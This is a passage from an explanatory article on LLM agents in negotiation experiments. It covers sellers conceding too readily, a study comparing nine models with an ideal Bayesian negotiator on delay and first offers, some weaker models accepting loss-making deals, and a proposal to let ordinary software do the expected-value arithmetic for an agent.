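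The informed sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for anything in return. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they told both sides that "making a deal is important" and that they should seriously consider any reasonable offer. But the buyers had the same instructions and conceded less, so the instructions can't fully explain it. The buyer also gained when the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. Under such instructions, an agent negotiating in ordinary messages might be too quick to interpret a reply as agreement, as well as too quick to agree. In this experiment, though, acceptances were formal moves, so the agents didn't have to infer them from messages.

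### Offers that work as questions

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) compared agents with an ideal Bayesian negotiator. In their game, a supplier and a retailer negotiate a quantity of goods and a payment. The retailer knows whether demand will be high (around 80 units) or low (around 40), while the supplier knows only that the two are equally likely. Both lose value with every round of delay. In the ideal, a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, each side chooses its best move given its beliefs and updates those beliefs sensibly after each offer.

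Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba reached a deal in 98.9% of the 2,160 main negotiations and achieved 95.4% of the possible gain before any deduction for delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for the ideal negotiators. After the researchers deducted for delay at rates they had set, the models kept 66% of the gain and the ideal negotiators kept 96%. The size of this loss depends on those rates, and a real exchange between agents may take only seconds.

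Part of the delay came from the suppliers' first offers. An ideal supplier starts with an offer that a high-demand retailer will accept and a low-demand retailer will counter, so the response reveals the retailer's type. The models' first offers averaged 60.5 units, almost exactly halfway between the two types. The models took account of their uncertainty about the retailer but did little to reduce it. An agent that responds to the bicycle buyer's deferral by cutting the price to $950 makes a similar mistake, because it gives up $50 without learning whether the price was the problem.

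The agents also made mistakes that better knowledge of the other side wouldn't have prevented. The weakest model from each company accepted deals that lost one side money in 19.2% of negotiations on average, despite instructions to refuse them. The rate for the strongest models was zero. Most of these deals came from two older models that don't reason at length before answering. A simple program that checked the profit before each acceptance would have caught these deals. As in most such games, the agents that Liang and Xu tested accepted by filling in a form.

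A program can do the arithmetic for the bicycle seller too. The language model would read the reply and estimate the probability of a sale. Ordinary software would then calculate the value of waiting, taking the $900, and asking, and allow the agent to choose only the best of the three. Even a badly overconfident model would do little harm. If it put the chance of a sale at 90%, the software would calculate a value of $970 for waiting and $981 for asking, so the agent would ask.
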